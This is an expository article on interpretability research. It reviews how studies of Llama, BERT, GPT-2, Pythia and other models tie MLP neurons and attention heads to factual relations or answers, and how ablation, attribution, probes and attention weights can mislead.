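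Average precision depends only on how the prompts rank by activation. A neuron whose activation is 0.02 on every prompt about chief executives and 0.01 on all others gets a perfect score, even if the difference is too small to affect the answer. A neuron whose activation reliably drops for the relation gets a low score, whereas Yona and colleagues' formula would give it a high one. A neuron that detects the word "CEO" would score very well, because the template puts that word in every prompt for the relation. The tests in other languages make it unlikely that all the neurons just detect a word.

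The score also favours neurons that cover the whole relation over those that cover part of it. Google DeepMind's team found a neuron in layer 5 of Pythia-2.8b that, given a baseball player and another athlete, is more active on the baseball player about 89% of the time. Replacing its activation with the average lowered the model's typical probability for the right sport on baseball players from about 85% to 75%. In a search for neurons tied to athletes' sports in general, a neuron like this would rank below one that responds weakly to every athlete. It may not be specific to baseball, since it was also active on "External" in "External Links" in Wikipedia text.

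For each relation, Liu and colleagues kept the 3,000 highest-scoring units out of 835,584 in Llama-2-7B, or 0.36%. They chose this number because it covered the relations well without making the sets too large. But a fixed number gives every relation 3,000 "relation-specific neurons", even if some of them score low. The results were similar when they used only the gate values, so the main findings don't seem to depend on their broad definition of a neuron.

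Most of the selected units were in the middle layers, later than the entity-selective neurons in Qwen2.5-7B. This fits the usual account that the model identifies the subject first, though the two studies used different models and different scores.

### What happens without them

Liu and colleagues set a relation's 3,000 units to zero and tested the model on the held-out facts. Accuracy fell clearly for most relations. Zeroing 3,000 random units made little difference on average over ten draws.

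Random units are a fairly weak control because they come from every layer and many may do little on these prompts. Units selected for other relations are a better control because they come from the same procedure and mostly from the same layers. On average, zeroing one relation's units had little effect on the other relations until the number of zeroed units reached 3,000 or 10,000, depending on the relation. This is stronger evidence than the random control provides that the units are tied to particular relations. Headquarters was an exception at the high end of the range, where zeroing its top 50,000 units brought accuracy on every relation close to zero.

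Zeroing units usually reduced accuracy on the relation itself only partially. With 3,000 units zeroed, accuracy fell to zero in only one case, the countries of landmarks in the 13B model. The number of units needed also varied widely. In the 7B model, zeroing just 50 units cut accuracy on the constellations of stars from 80% to 50%. For people's occupations, the model still got about 20% right with 50,000 units (6% of the total) zeroed.

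Liu and colleagues propose that the neurons have a cumulative effect. To test this, they took the held-out facts that the 7B model still recalled with the top 1,000 neurons zeroed but not with the top 3,000 zeroed, and then zeroed only the neurons ranked 1,001 to 3,000. Their results for the 12 relations add up to 25 failures on 103 facts. The model still recalled the other 78, which it failed on only when both groups were zeroed. The main exceptions were facts about mothers and positions in sport, where zeroing the 2,000 neurons alone made the model fail on five of seven and 11 of 20 facts, respectively.

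One would expect this if the units can partly replace each other. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* describes a small example in Llama 3.1 8B, a group of six neurons that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". KL divergence measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original, with zero meaning no change. With most other MLP neurons in the same six layers switched off, the divergence was 0.06 when all six neurons were working and 4.56 when none were. Removing any one of the six, including the strongest, left it between 0.06 and 0.07, even though the strongest could restore most of the behaviour on its own. Testing one neuron at a time would therefore have suggested that none of them mattered.

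Another group from the same work, which copies names from earlier in the text, is less redundant. Removing one of its neurons raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. A single neuron can also matter for a relation. Arora and colleagues scaled one neuron in layer 23 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct between zero and twice its normal activation on 50 questions about state capitals. In most of them, this could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". According to its automatic description, the neuron responds to the phrase "is" when referring to state capitals, so its role might be narrower than the whole relation.

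Liu and colleagues suspected that some facts in a relation survive when others don't because models store common facts more robustly. The training data for Llama-2 isn't public, so they estimated how common each fact was by counting the documents in Dolma, an open collection of training text, that mention both the subject and the answer. Facts that the model still recalled after losing 3,000 units were more common on average than facts it didn't, in all but three relations for the 7B model and all but two for the 13B model. The difference was statistically significant only in the 13B model (p = 0.03, against 0.11 in the 7B model). A partial drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the label is wrong, but the result depends on which facts the researcher tests.

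### Neurons shared between relations

In the 7B model, the mother and father relations share 2,053 of their 3,000 units, while two random sets of that size would share about 11. Shared subjects may explain much of that overlap. But occupation and position in sport share 297 units even though they have almost no subjects in common, perhaps because a sport is a kind of occupation. That is still far more than chance would produce, so a "relation-specific" unit can belong to more than one relation.

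The overlap between two relations' sets of neurons does not reliably predict how removing one set affects the other relation. The sets for a company's chief executive and its headquarters overlap considerably, but zeroing the first slightly improved accuracy on the second in both models. Zeroing the neurons for an athlete's sport badly impaired recall of the athlete's position, but zeroing those for position did not do the same to recall of the sport. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model has to determine the sport before the position. Zeroing also affected some relations with little obvious connection to the one removed. In both models, zeroing the neurons for constellations lowered accuracy on the continents of landmarks, possibly because both relations involve location.

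Improvements like the one for headquarters were more common in the 7B model. Its accuracy on questions about people's mothers rose when Liu and colleagues zeroed the units for any of five other relations. They call this interference, suggesting that units for one relation can disrupt the model's recall of another. This is plausible, but each relation has only 50 test facts, so one extra correct answer raises accuracy by 2 percentage points. The smaller gains could come from a few facts that the model was already close to getting right.

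Zeroing the same kind of unit can also have opposite effects in models of different sizes. Zeroing the units for landmarks' countries improved accuracy on the landmarks' continents in the 7B model but reduced it in the 13B model, where location relations share many more units. Liu and colleagues suggest that the larger model uses the country to help predict the continent.

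## Finding MLP neurons tied to a particular answer

The narrowest label ties a neuron to one answer, such as "Ottawa". This could mean that the neuron helps the model recall that Ottawa is Canada's capital, or that it promotes the word "Ottawa" in any context. Researchers first claimed to have found neurons that help recall specific facts in 2021, but much of the work since then has cast doubt on that claim.

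### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an older model that fills in a blank using the text on both sides. They gave it prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and searched for MLP neurons at the blank's position that raise the probability of "Dublin". They called these knowledge neurons.

They scored the neurons with integrated gradients, a general method for dividing a model's output among its parts. If *n* is a neuron's normal activation and *P*′ is the slope of the right answer's probability as that activation changes,

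attribution = *n* × ∫₀¹ *P*′(α*n*) dα

In other words, one raises the neuron's activation from zero to its normal value, averages the slope along the way and multiplies the average by *n*. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 steps.

Averaging the slopes matters because probabilities flatten out as they approach 1. Suppose a neuron's activation is normally 4, and the slopes at 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 0.25, 0.17, 0.09 and 0.03. Using only the slope at 4 would give a score of 4 × 0.03 = 0.12. Using the average slope gives 4 × 0.135 = 0.54, which better reflects how much the neuron contributed.

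If only one neuron changes at a time, as in the published formula, the exact integral is the answer's normal probability minus its probability with that neuron at zero. But BERT has 36,864 MLP neurons, and the search took only 13.3 seconds for a fact with nine prompts, so Dai and colleagues must have raised many neurons' activations together. In that case, the scores also depend on how the neurons interact, and a high score doesn't guarantee that zeroing that neuron alone would lower the answer's probability.

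The next steps filter the neurons across paraphrases:

1. Write several prompts for the same fact. The dataset has 8.63 templates per relation on average.
2. For each prompt, keep the neurons that score above 20% of the highest score.
3. Keep only those that pass in a large enough share of the prompts, initially 70%.
4. Adjust this share in steps of five percentage points until the relation's facts have between two and five neurons each, on average.

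Because of the last step, the average of 4.13 neurons per fact is weak evidence of how many neurons BERT uses. Filtering across paraphrases removes neurons that respond to one particular wording, but not neurons that score highly on every prompt about every fact, since those would pass in all the paraphrases too.

Checking for such neurons requires comparing different facts. Dai and colleagues found that two facts from the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, and two facts from different relations shared 0.09. When they selected neurons by activation instead of attribution, the figures were 2.85 and 1.92, so the neurons selected by attribution were far more selective. Still, about 30% of a fact's neurons were also found for another fact in the same relation, and the label "expresses a single fact" is too narrow for those.

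Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, for example from 0.60 to 0.43. Doubling their activations raised it by 31%. The neurons therefore contribute to the answer, but without them BERT usually still gives it most of its original probability.

Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts by editing the neurons' output vectors. They subtracted the old answer's vector from each one and added eight times the new answer's vector. The new answer became the top prediction in 34.4% of cases, while the same edit to random neurons never succeeded. This is good evidence that the chosen neurons are active on the prompt and can influence the prediction. But the edit would work on any neuron with enough influence, whatever its original output vector was, so its success is only weak evidence that the chosen neurons stored the old fact.

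### Keys and values

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) introduced the idea that a neuron might hold a fact. They describe each neuron as a small memory with a key, the vector it compares with the residual stream, and a value, the vector it writes back to the stream. In a neuron for Ireland's capital, the key would match "the capital of Ireland" and the value would make "Dublin" a more likely output.

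Researchers can therefore check both what activates a neuron and which tokens it promotes. A neuron tied to the fact and one tied to the word "Dublin" would both promote that word, so researchers can distinguish them only by what activates them.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues examined 160 neurons in a 16-layer language model. For each neuron, they asked people to look for patterns in the 25 pieces of text that activated it most. People found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average, which makes it hard to label a neuron with a single fact. In the upper layers, the token that a neuron promoted most was the next word of its most activating text up to 3.5% of the time. That is thousands of times more often than chance, but it still means that the key and value rarely match as closely as in the Dublin example.

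A typical input activated hundreds of neurons per layer. In at least 68% of examples, the top token of the layer's combined output was not the top token of any of its neurons. When at least one neuron's top token did match the layer's, it was a very common word, like "the" or "of", 60% of the time. A layer's top token can therefore be "Dublin" even if none of its neurons has "Dublin" as its top token.

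### The same search finds grammar

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024), Niu, Liu and colleagues applied Dai and colleagues' search to grammar, using sentences in which BERT has to predict a word like "this" or "these" to match a noun. They found one neuron for most of the singular cases and another for all the plural ones, both in the same upper layers as the neurons for facts.

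Zeroing the plural neuron lowered the probability of "these" and "those", and also of other plural words that weren't used to find the neuron, such as "both" and "several". It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can precede a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but occurs more often with plurals. Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons hold "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. These patterns reflect which words tend to occur together.

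Because the search also finds grammar neurons, a neuron that passes it isn't necessarily a knowledge neuron. The neurons found for facts may still be labelled correctly, since one method could find both kinds. The stronger objection is that the neurons seldom determine the model's answer. Zeroing the grammar neurons changed at most 5.2% of BERT's choices. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which edits to knowledge neurons made the model give the new answer between 1.7% and 47.9% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

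They also tested whether edited facts behave like knowledge, using ROME, which changes one MLP weight matrix. After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave Rome as the capital of Canada, but it still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". This suggests that the edit changed a one-way link between two phrases. The test is demanding, though, because language models often learn a fact in only one direction, even without editing.

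### The same neurons for almost every fact

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) repeated the attribution on the 3,072 neurons in GPT-2 Small's last MLP layer, taking the 20 highest-ranked neurons for each of 20 factual prompts. Eight neurons each appeared in the lists for 16 to 19 of the prompts. If the highest-ranked neurons stored particular facts, they should have differed between prompts about, say, Paris and Jupiter.

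Zeroing a prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8.0 percentage points on average. The probability rose by up to 24.3 points for 17 prompts, barely changed for two and fell by 2.1 points for one. Balogh explains that these neurons push the prediction towards function words such as "the" and "in", so zeroing them leaves more probability for the answer that attention has already supplied.

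Zeroing the top-ranked neurons helps the answer, which is surprising because neurons with large positive attributions should mostly support it. Balogh may have ranked the neurons by the size of their scores and ignored the sign, or the neurons may interact strongly. He doesn't say which. If he ignored the sign, his lists would include neurons that work against the answer, which Dai and colleagues' threshold would have excluded.

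Two further experiments fit his account. In five pairs of countries, he copied the activations of the top 20 neurons from one country's prompt into the other's, and the model never switched to the first country's capital. He treats this only as an illustration because there were so few pairs. He also added up the outputs of the roughly 3,040 neurons outside a group of 27 he had labelled by hand, using 160 factual prompts. The right answer was among the top ten tokens for only 18 prompts. "Second" ranked first after "300,000 km per", but "Paris" ranked 6,092nd for France, and none of the 15 capitals reached the top ten.

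This is decent evidence that the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small doesn't supply capitals. Earlier MLP layers still might, because on the usual account the model adds facts about France much earlier, at the word "France". Balogh limits the claim to this layer of this model and calls it an open question whether BERT's knowledge neurons are any different.

Dai and colleagues found that facts from different relations share only 0.09 neurons on average in BERT, which suggests that no small group of neurons dominates the attributions for almost every fact. Unlike BERT, GPT-2 has to predict the next word in running text. "The capital of France is" could easily continue with "the" or "a", so neurons that promote function words have much more influence in GPT-2.

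### A neuron that signals a state without controlling it

Balogh's most thoroughly studied neuron, N2123 in the same layer, shows that a reliable signal need not be a cause. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026), Balogh compared it with seven neurons that are active on most tokens. N2123 was active on 0.5% of tokens when all seven were active and on 94.7% when none were. He also tested 1,000 random groups of eight neurons with roughly similar rates of activity. The widest gap in any of them was 53.5 percentage points, compared with 94.3 for the real group, so activity rates alone don't explain the pattern.

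The two states also differ in how much the layer matters. Balogh zeroed the whole layer and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Perplexity rose by 43.3% for tokens where none of the seven neurons were active and by 10.1% where all of them were. N2123 therefore marks quite accurately the tokens for which the layer matters most.

Zeroing N2123 itself changed perplexity by less than 0.1% in every state. Forcing it to be active where it normally isn't had no measurable effect. Balogh compares the neuron to a display that shows the result of a vote, since removing the display wouldn't change the result.

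Self-repair can't easily explain this result, because there is no later layer to make up for the missing neuron. A small output doesn't explain it either. N2123 belongs to a group of five neurons that are nearly always active together, and the group supplies 54% of the size of the layer's output on tokens where N2123 is strongly active. Yet zeroing all five raised perplexity by only 0.2%. They push the output towards a few common words that the rest of the model usually favours anyway.

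The two papers differ on how often N2123 is active. The first paper counts it as active on 11.3% of tokens, using a threshold of 0.1. *Darkness Visible* reports 70.9% at that threshold and 11.3% at a threshold of 1.0. *Darkness Visible* ignores the sign of the activation, which may account for part of the gap but probably not all of it.

It is also unclear whether larger models have a neuron like this. Balogh found no comparable pattern in neuron 2123 of two larger GPT-2 models, but each model learns its own weights, so a similar neuron could have a different number.

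### An answer or a type of answer

A single neuron in layer 23 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct can switch the model's answer from the capital to the state on most of the test questions about state capitals. The contrast with N2123 is partly due to how the two neurons were tested. Arora and colleagues chose their neuron because it had a high attribution on one of these questions, and they measured its effect on the same kind of question, while Balogh averaged N2123's effect over ordinary text. A modest effect can also change the top answer when the capital and state have close scores, but it would hardly change such an average.

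The neuron has this effect for many different capitals, so it is not tied to a single answer. Turning it down changes the model's output from "Austin" to "Texas", so it seems to help determine what type of place the model outputs. In the terms used for OLMo-7B, it looks closer to a relation-answer component than a fact-answer one.

The neuron might raise the names of capitals in general, as relation heads do, or it might help the model get from a state to its capital. Arora and colleagues favour the second explanation. One could test the first by checking whether the neuron's output also raises "Paris" and "Ottawa", and by scaling it on questions about countries.

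For the question about Dallas, Arora and colleagues did find neurons that look more specific. Their "say Austin" group contains three neurons in the last two of the model's 32 layers, separate from the four in the "say a capital" group. Steering either group changed the top answer. But the automatic description of one "say Austin" neuron is "words ending in 'un'", which suggests that it responds to a pattern of letters or sounds. Such a neuron could help produce "Austin" without any connection to Texas. Calling the group specific to the fact would require evidence that it is inactive when the model names Austin for some other reason.

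### Looking up an athlete's sport

The baseball neuron in Pythia-2.8b comes closer to being tied to one answer, since it favours the word "baseball" for many athletes. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found it while trying to explain, neuron by neuron, how the model recalls a sport from a name like "Michael Jordan" (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023, *Fact Finding*).

Google DeepMind's team first narrowed the problem to 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football and whose sport the model knew. Early attention heads combine the parts of the name at its last token. MLP layers 2 to 6 then produce a vector there that contains the sport, and later heads copy the sport to the end of the prompt. The team replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with a simple readout based on one attention head, and accuracy was still 98%. For two-token names, they reduced the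 lookup to the five MLP layers alone and still got 86% right.

That left about 51,000 neurons to explain. The simplest hypothesis was that individual neurons recognise full names. A neuron that is active only when the first name is Michael and the surname is Jordan could then write everything the model knows about him. Google DeepMind's team tested this with a measure that compares a neuron's average activation on four kinds of name:

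excess = (Michael Jordan) − (Michael, other surname) − (other first name, Jordan) + (neither)

A neuron that activates only when both names are present gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, while one that adds up evidence from each name gives, for example, 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. For the neurons that feed most directly into the later heads, typically only about 23% of the excess arose in the neuron itself. The rest was already in its input, so earlier layers had done much of the combining. Cutting the connections between the MLP layers also made the model worse, which shouldn't have happened if each layer were recognising names independently.

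The second hypothesis was that early layers scramble each full name into a vector unrelated to those of similar names, a step programmers call hashing, and later layers look up the scrambled version. Scrambling would help because a neuron that only adds up evidence from separate names can't be active for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, who both play basketball, without also being active for a Michael Duncan or a Tim Jordan.

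The sport became steadily easier to read from the vector with each layer, whereas the strict form of the hypothesis predicts that it would be unreadable until the lookup begins. The MLP layers also responded differently to familiar and unfamiliar names from the start, although pure scrambling shouldn't depend on familiarity. In support of the hypothesis, their outputs went 60% to 70% of the way towards removing the additive relation between similar names. A looser version could still be right, but the team found it very hard to prove or disprove.

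Even the baseball neuron had a mixed role. Its input pattern partly matches the vector it writes, so it partly amplifies an answer that earlier layers have already computed. When the team removed the matching part of its input, it still gave a baseball player a higher activation than another athlete 83% of the time, down from 89%, so it also does some of the lookup itself. Setting the neuron to zero lowered the model's typical probability for the right sport on baseball players from about 85% to 57%, a much larger fall than setting it to its average did. But it is one neuron among thousands, and the team did not find a set of similar neurons that would explain the rest.

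Nanda and colleagues say they largely failed to explain how the five layers work, and suggest there may be little to explain. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help work out what George Brett plays, so the network has to memorise each case. There is no reason to expect training to arrange thousands of unrelated cases into parts that people can read. The researchers also trained small networks to memorise arbitrary labels for pairs of numbers. These were no easier to interpret, even though the researchers had all the data.

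One study of how models recall athletes' sports recommends treating the early MLP layers as a lookup table and studying the vectors it produces. This is sensible advice for those facts, but the study tested only a few hypotheses, and facts with more regular structure might be easier to trace.

### Facts stored in the subject's vector

More recent theory describes how a model could recall facts without neurons dedicated to particular facts. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) studies small one-layer transformers that memorise random facts. In this account, the vector for each subject is a sum of vectors for all its answers. The vector for Canada would contain parts for Ottawa, North America and the dollar, and the MLP layer would use the relation in the prompt to select one of them.

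They prove that, with *N* subjects and *R* relations, such a model can work with vectors of length 6*R* log *N* + 1 and a number of MLP neurons proportional to *R* log *N*. Squaring the number of subjects would roughly double both. The MLP layer can be this small because the facts are stored in the subjects' vectors. If the layer were itself the lookup table, its size would have to grow in proportion to the number of facts.

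Ravfogel and colleagues found that ordinary training produces this structure. In their clearest test, they froze the MLP layer of a trained model and gave the subjects new vectors that encoded an entirely different set of facts. The model still answered correctly. The MLP neurons can't have stored the original facts, because they worked just as well for facts they weren't trained on.

So far, this is mostly a reason to take the possibility seriously in real language models. In the synthetic task, every subject is a single token with its own learned vector. "Michael Jordan" has no such vector, so the model must build one from the two names, and Nanda and colleagues could not explain that step. The theory fits the later stages of recall better. Under it, we would expect neurons that select a type of answer, like the "say a capital" neuron, and few tied to one fact.

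In a model that worked this way, neurons that select capitals could pass the usual tests for "Ottawa neurons". Attribution on the Canada prompt would pick them out, zeroing them would make "Ottawa" less likely, and the result would hold on paraphrases. We would need prompts about other countries to see that the same neurons also select "Paris" and "Cairo".

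## Why activity alone does not show function

How often a neuron is active on prompts about France does not show whether it helps the model recall that the capital of France is Paris. The two invented neurons below are both active on 95% of prompts about France and 3% of other prompts, so either could be labelled a "France neuron". The example ignores the final normalisation step and assumes that no later component responds to either neuron.

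| On "The capital of France is" | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 4 | 4 |
| Dot product of its output vector with the stored vector for "Paris" | 0.5 | 0 |
| Logit of "Paris" in the full model | 15 | 15 |
| Logit of "Paris" with the neuron set to zero | 13 | 15 |

Neuron A adds 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the score of the answer, and neuron B adds nothing. They have the same activity because a neuron's activity depends on the vector it uses to detect a pattern, while its effect depends on the vector it writes. A neuron's output goes only to later layers, so on a fixed text it can't influence the neuron's own activation. Replacing neuron A's output vector with zeros would leave its activity unchanged, so more activity data of this kind would never distinguish A from B. N2123 in GPT-2 Small is a real neuron somewhat like B, since it marks a state of its layer but has almost no effect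 on predictions.

Even as a description of activity, the label "France neuron" is accurate only for some mixes of prompts. If 100 of 10,000 prompts are about France, the neuron is active on 95 of them and on 297 of the other 9,900, so 76% of the prompts that activate it are not about France.

### Patterns that belong to the dataset

A common way to label a neuron is to read the texts that activate it most and look for what they share. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that this can go badly wrong when all the texts come from one source. They ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from Quora questions, Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels.

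Neuron 221 in the last layer seemed to need a different label for each dataset. The Quora sentences that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs. Those from the question-answering dataset described events and began with a date, and in those from the novels, characters took things out of pockets and briefcases.

To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Each set held the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction in BERT's vector space, or ten random sentences. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which source the sentences came from but not whether they were random.

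| Sentences in the set | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random | 29 | 14% |

The low figure for random sets suggests that the annotators weren't imagining the other patterns. But neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four sources, and random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did. A clear pattern is therefore poor evidence that the model uses that particular unit for anything.

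The counts for the four sources add up to only 25. They seem to count combinations of neuron and source, so they cover fewer than 25 neurons if some appeared more than once. The "neurons" are coordinates of BERT's final vector at the marker that opens each text, not MLP neurons. MLP neurons might do better than random directions, but a narrow set of texts can mislead someone about any kind of unit.

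Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of the vectors. Sentences from different sources occupy different regions of the space, and similar sentences lie close together. The sentences from one source that lie furthest in any given direction therefore often share a topic, but a different group of sentences lies furthest in that direction in another source.

Some patterns did hold in all four sources. For 915 common tokens, the researchers checked whether a token became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single source, 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs passed this test, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% passed in every source, which is still far above the rate expected by chance for all four. Someone working with one source would have found more than ten times as many patterns.

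Prompts built from one template are an even narrower source of text than Quora. A component that is active on "Canada has the capital city of" should also be active when news reports, encyclopedia articles and conversations mention capitals. Checking this only requires fixing the label and then running the model on new text.

### What the strongest activations hide

Automated labelling usually relies on very few examples. According to *Circuit Insights* (2025), the descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public website about the internal units of language models, seem to come from a method that selects the texts with the highest activations. Earlier work suggested that using more than five to ten texts adds little. Another method samples 15 texts, but only from the 1,000 with the highest activations.

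A neuron's top-activating examples can miss most of what it does. Suppose that, in a million tokens, a neuron has an activation of about 9 on 200 tokens, all of them names of capitals, and about 2 on 40,000 commas in lists. The top 15 examples would all be capitals, but activations total 1,800 on capitals and 80,000 on commas, so commas account for about 98% of the neuron's output. In models with a gated MLP, activations can also be strongly negative, which reverses the sign of the vector the neuron writes, and the top examples never include these cases.

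The strongest activations may still matter most for any one prediction, so a label based on them can be correct, but it describes only one use of the neuron. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025), switching a neuron off only within the range of activations associated with a concept did less damage to other concepts than switching it off completely. This suggests that weaker activations often serve other functions.

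Reading examples from the neuron's whole activation range, including some near zero, takes no more work than reading the top 15. A better test is to use the label to predict the neuron's activations on new text. Bills and colleagues did this with labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the labels had a correlation of at least 0.8 with actual behaviour for more than 1,000 neurons, but failed to capture it for the vast majority.

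### Words, positions and sentence forms

A component that is active whenever the model recalls a capital might be responding to the word "capital", the position of the answer or the form of the sentence. Prompts from a single template can't distinguish between these possibilities.

*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* ran into this problem even with heads selected by intervention. Its prompts contain a record that pairs a website with its IP address, followed by a question about one of the two, so the model copies the answer from the prompt and doesn't have to recall it. In each of five models, the study chose 20 heads that mattered more for this task than for control questions. It then trained a simple classifier on the heads' outputs to detect when a model was retrieving network information.

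The classifiers separated held-out examples perfectly. But they also flagged every prompt that asked for the website's IP address without giving any record, so they were at least partly detecting the wording of the question. The researchers then discarded heads that responded to network vocabulary alone. The share of these prompts flagged fell from 100% to zero in the three Qwen models but stayed at 100% in the two Gemma models. Accuracy on the held-out examples changed by at most 0.3 percentage points, so it did not reveal the problem or the difference between the models.

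The same kind of control works for facts. "The company has the capital to" keeps the word "capital" but drops the meaning "capital city", the reverse of the earlier paraphrase about the seat of government. Adding an unrelated sentence before the prompt changes the answer's position. If the component's activity follows the word or the position, its label should describe that word or position.

### Information that the model doesn't use

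A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property from a model's activations. Even if a probe can read the relation "has capital" from a head's output, the head may not supply that relation to the rest of the model.

The classifiers in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, which picked the right relation out of five about 90% of the time, were probes of this kind. With 16 relations, their average F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was between 67% and 72%. Scores varied widely by relation, and in Llama 3.1 8B the score was 99% for the constellation of a star but 40% for "part of".

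The researchers then divided each prediction among the heads by multiplying each of the probe's inputs by its weight in the probe and adding up the products for each head. They warn that the resulting scores explain the probe's decision, not the model's computation. The weights come from training the probe, and later layers of the model might not use those inputs at all. A high score therefore only makes a head a good candidate for a relation head.

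They also checked whether the probes relied on words characteristic of each relation. The tokens that contributed most to a prediction matched those words only weakly, with a correlation of about 0.1, and only 5% to 8% of errors clearly fitted a word-based shortcut. These results suggest that the probes did not rely mainly on such words, but they don't show whether the model uses the information the probes detect.

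A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, because the two can read along different directions. Suppose the stream is (1, 0) for singular subjects and (−1, 0) for plural ones. A probe that reads the first coordinate will always be right. But if the stored vectors for "is" and "are" differ only in the second coordinate, the model's output can't reflect the distinction. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) found a milder version of this early in the training of Pythia-6.9B, when a probe could tell singular from plural subjects before the model's predictions reflected the difference.

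The clearest demonstration is in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer models with one head per layer to close brackets in the right order, as in "([{}])". To do this, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. A probe could also read how deeply the brackets were nested, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true depth on harder versions of the task. Removing the directions the probe used didn't lower the models' accuracy.

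By contrast, blocking attention to the matching open bracket cut accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random connection. The models may still use depth to some extent, since further interventions inside the attention mechanism suggested that depth and distance help determine where the head attends. "Unused" here means that the models could do without those directions in the residual stream.

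Larger models can show a similar gap. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) recovered the broader category of a concept from the activations of four models, with accuracy between about 0.5 and 0.9. In two Llama models, the directions used to do this also had a fair amount of influence on predictions. In Qwen3 14B, they often had little influence, even where the category was reasonably easy to recover.

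The network-data researchers also found that a neuron can be important without being readable. The "neurons" in their two rankings, one by ablation and one by correlation, are single coordinates of a head's output. In Qwen3-8B, a classifier that used the whole output of one head scored 1, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The coordinate with the largest effect on the answer scored 0.665 as a classifier, little better than the average of 0.633 for randomly chosen coordinates from the same head.

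Agreement between the two rankings doesn't guarantee a reliable label either. In Qwen3.5-4B, the only model where both rankings picked the same coordinate, that coordinate scored 1.000 on the original data but 0.535 on network records from a different source. The classifier using whole heads still scored 1.000 on those records. These results come from one run per model on a copying task, so the gap could be quite different for factual recall.

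Researchers should first test a probe on a model with random weights, because it can appear to succeed even there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a probe could predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from a BERT model with random weights. To check a relation probe, one can run it on 20 copies of the model, each with different random weights. If training made no difference, the probability that the trained model would beat all 20 is at most 1 in 21, or just under 5%. Beating them all would show that the result depends on training, but only removing or changing the information the probe finds can show that the model uses it.

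### High attention to a token

Attention patterns are easy to plot, and a head that puts most of its weight on "Canada" seems to be copying something from "Canada". But what it adds also depends on the length and direction of the copied vector. Suppose a head at "of" writes along a single direction:

| Token | Attention weight | Copied value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token of the text | 0.7 | −0.5 | −0.35 |
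| Canada | 0.2 | 5 | 1.00 |
| capital | 0.1 | 3.5 | 0.35 |
| Total | 1 | | 1.00 |

The token with 70% of the attention slightly reduces the output, and "Canada", with 20%, supplies as much as the whole total.

Real heads often behave like this. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) found that BERT's heads give large weights to the marker that separates pieces of text, but copy little from it because its vectors are short. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, added direction to the calculation:

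contribution = attention weight × (length of copied vector / length of output) × cosine of the angle between them

In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first token received 71% of the attention on average but supplied only 14% of the output. The paper gives identical figures for the 3B model, so one set may be a copying error. In the 1B model, the gap was smaller, at 63% and 24%.

These figures alone don't show that contribution is a better measure, since by definition it depends on the size of the vectors. Cunningham and Muça Cirone compared contribution with attention by deleting the vectors copied from tokens that each measure ranked highly, leaving out first tokens and similar tokens. In four models, deleting the vectors from the tokens with the highest contributions generally harmed predictions more than deleting those from the tokens with the most attention.

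The first token also affects the output. Shrinking its copied vector towards zero in LLaMA-3.1-8B made the model's predictions steadily worse. The vector tends to point away from those of other tokens, and may cancel the noise that many small attention weights would otherwise add. This also matters for information flow routes, which rely on the kind of distance measure that Cunningham and Muça Cirone criticise for failing to distinguish vectors that support the output from vectors that oppose it.

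A source token can contribute heavily to a head's output without contributing much to the answer, because most of that output may be irrelevant to "Ottawa". Splitting direct logit attribution by source token measures each token's direct contribution to the answer, using quantities from the same run. It leaves out any effects through later layers.

### Labels that can fail

Activity data is still useful. One run of the model on a prompt records every head and neuron at once, so 160 facts need 160 runs. Removing 350,000 neurons one at a time for each fact would take 56 million runs. Gradient methods can estimate the effects of these removals much faster, but Sharkey and colleagues point out that they are only approximations. Activity data can also draw attention to components that nobody had thought to test. If a neuron's activation is zero throughout a prompt, it writes nothing there, so activity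 data can rule out that it promotes the answer on that prompt.

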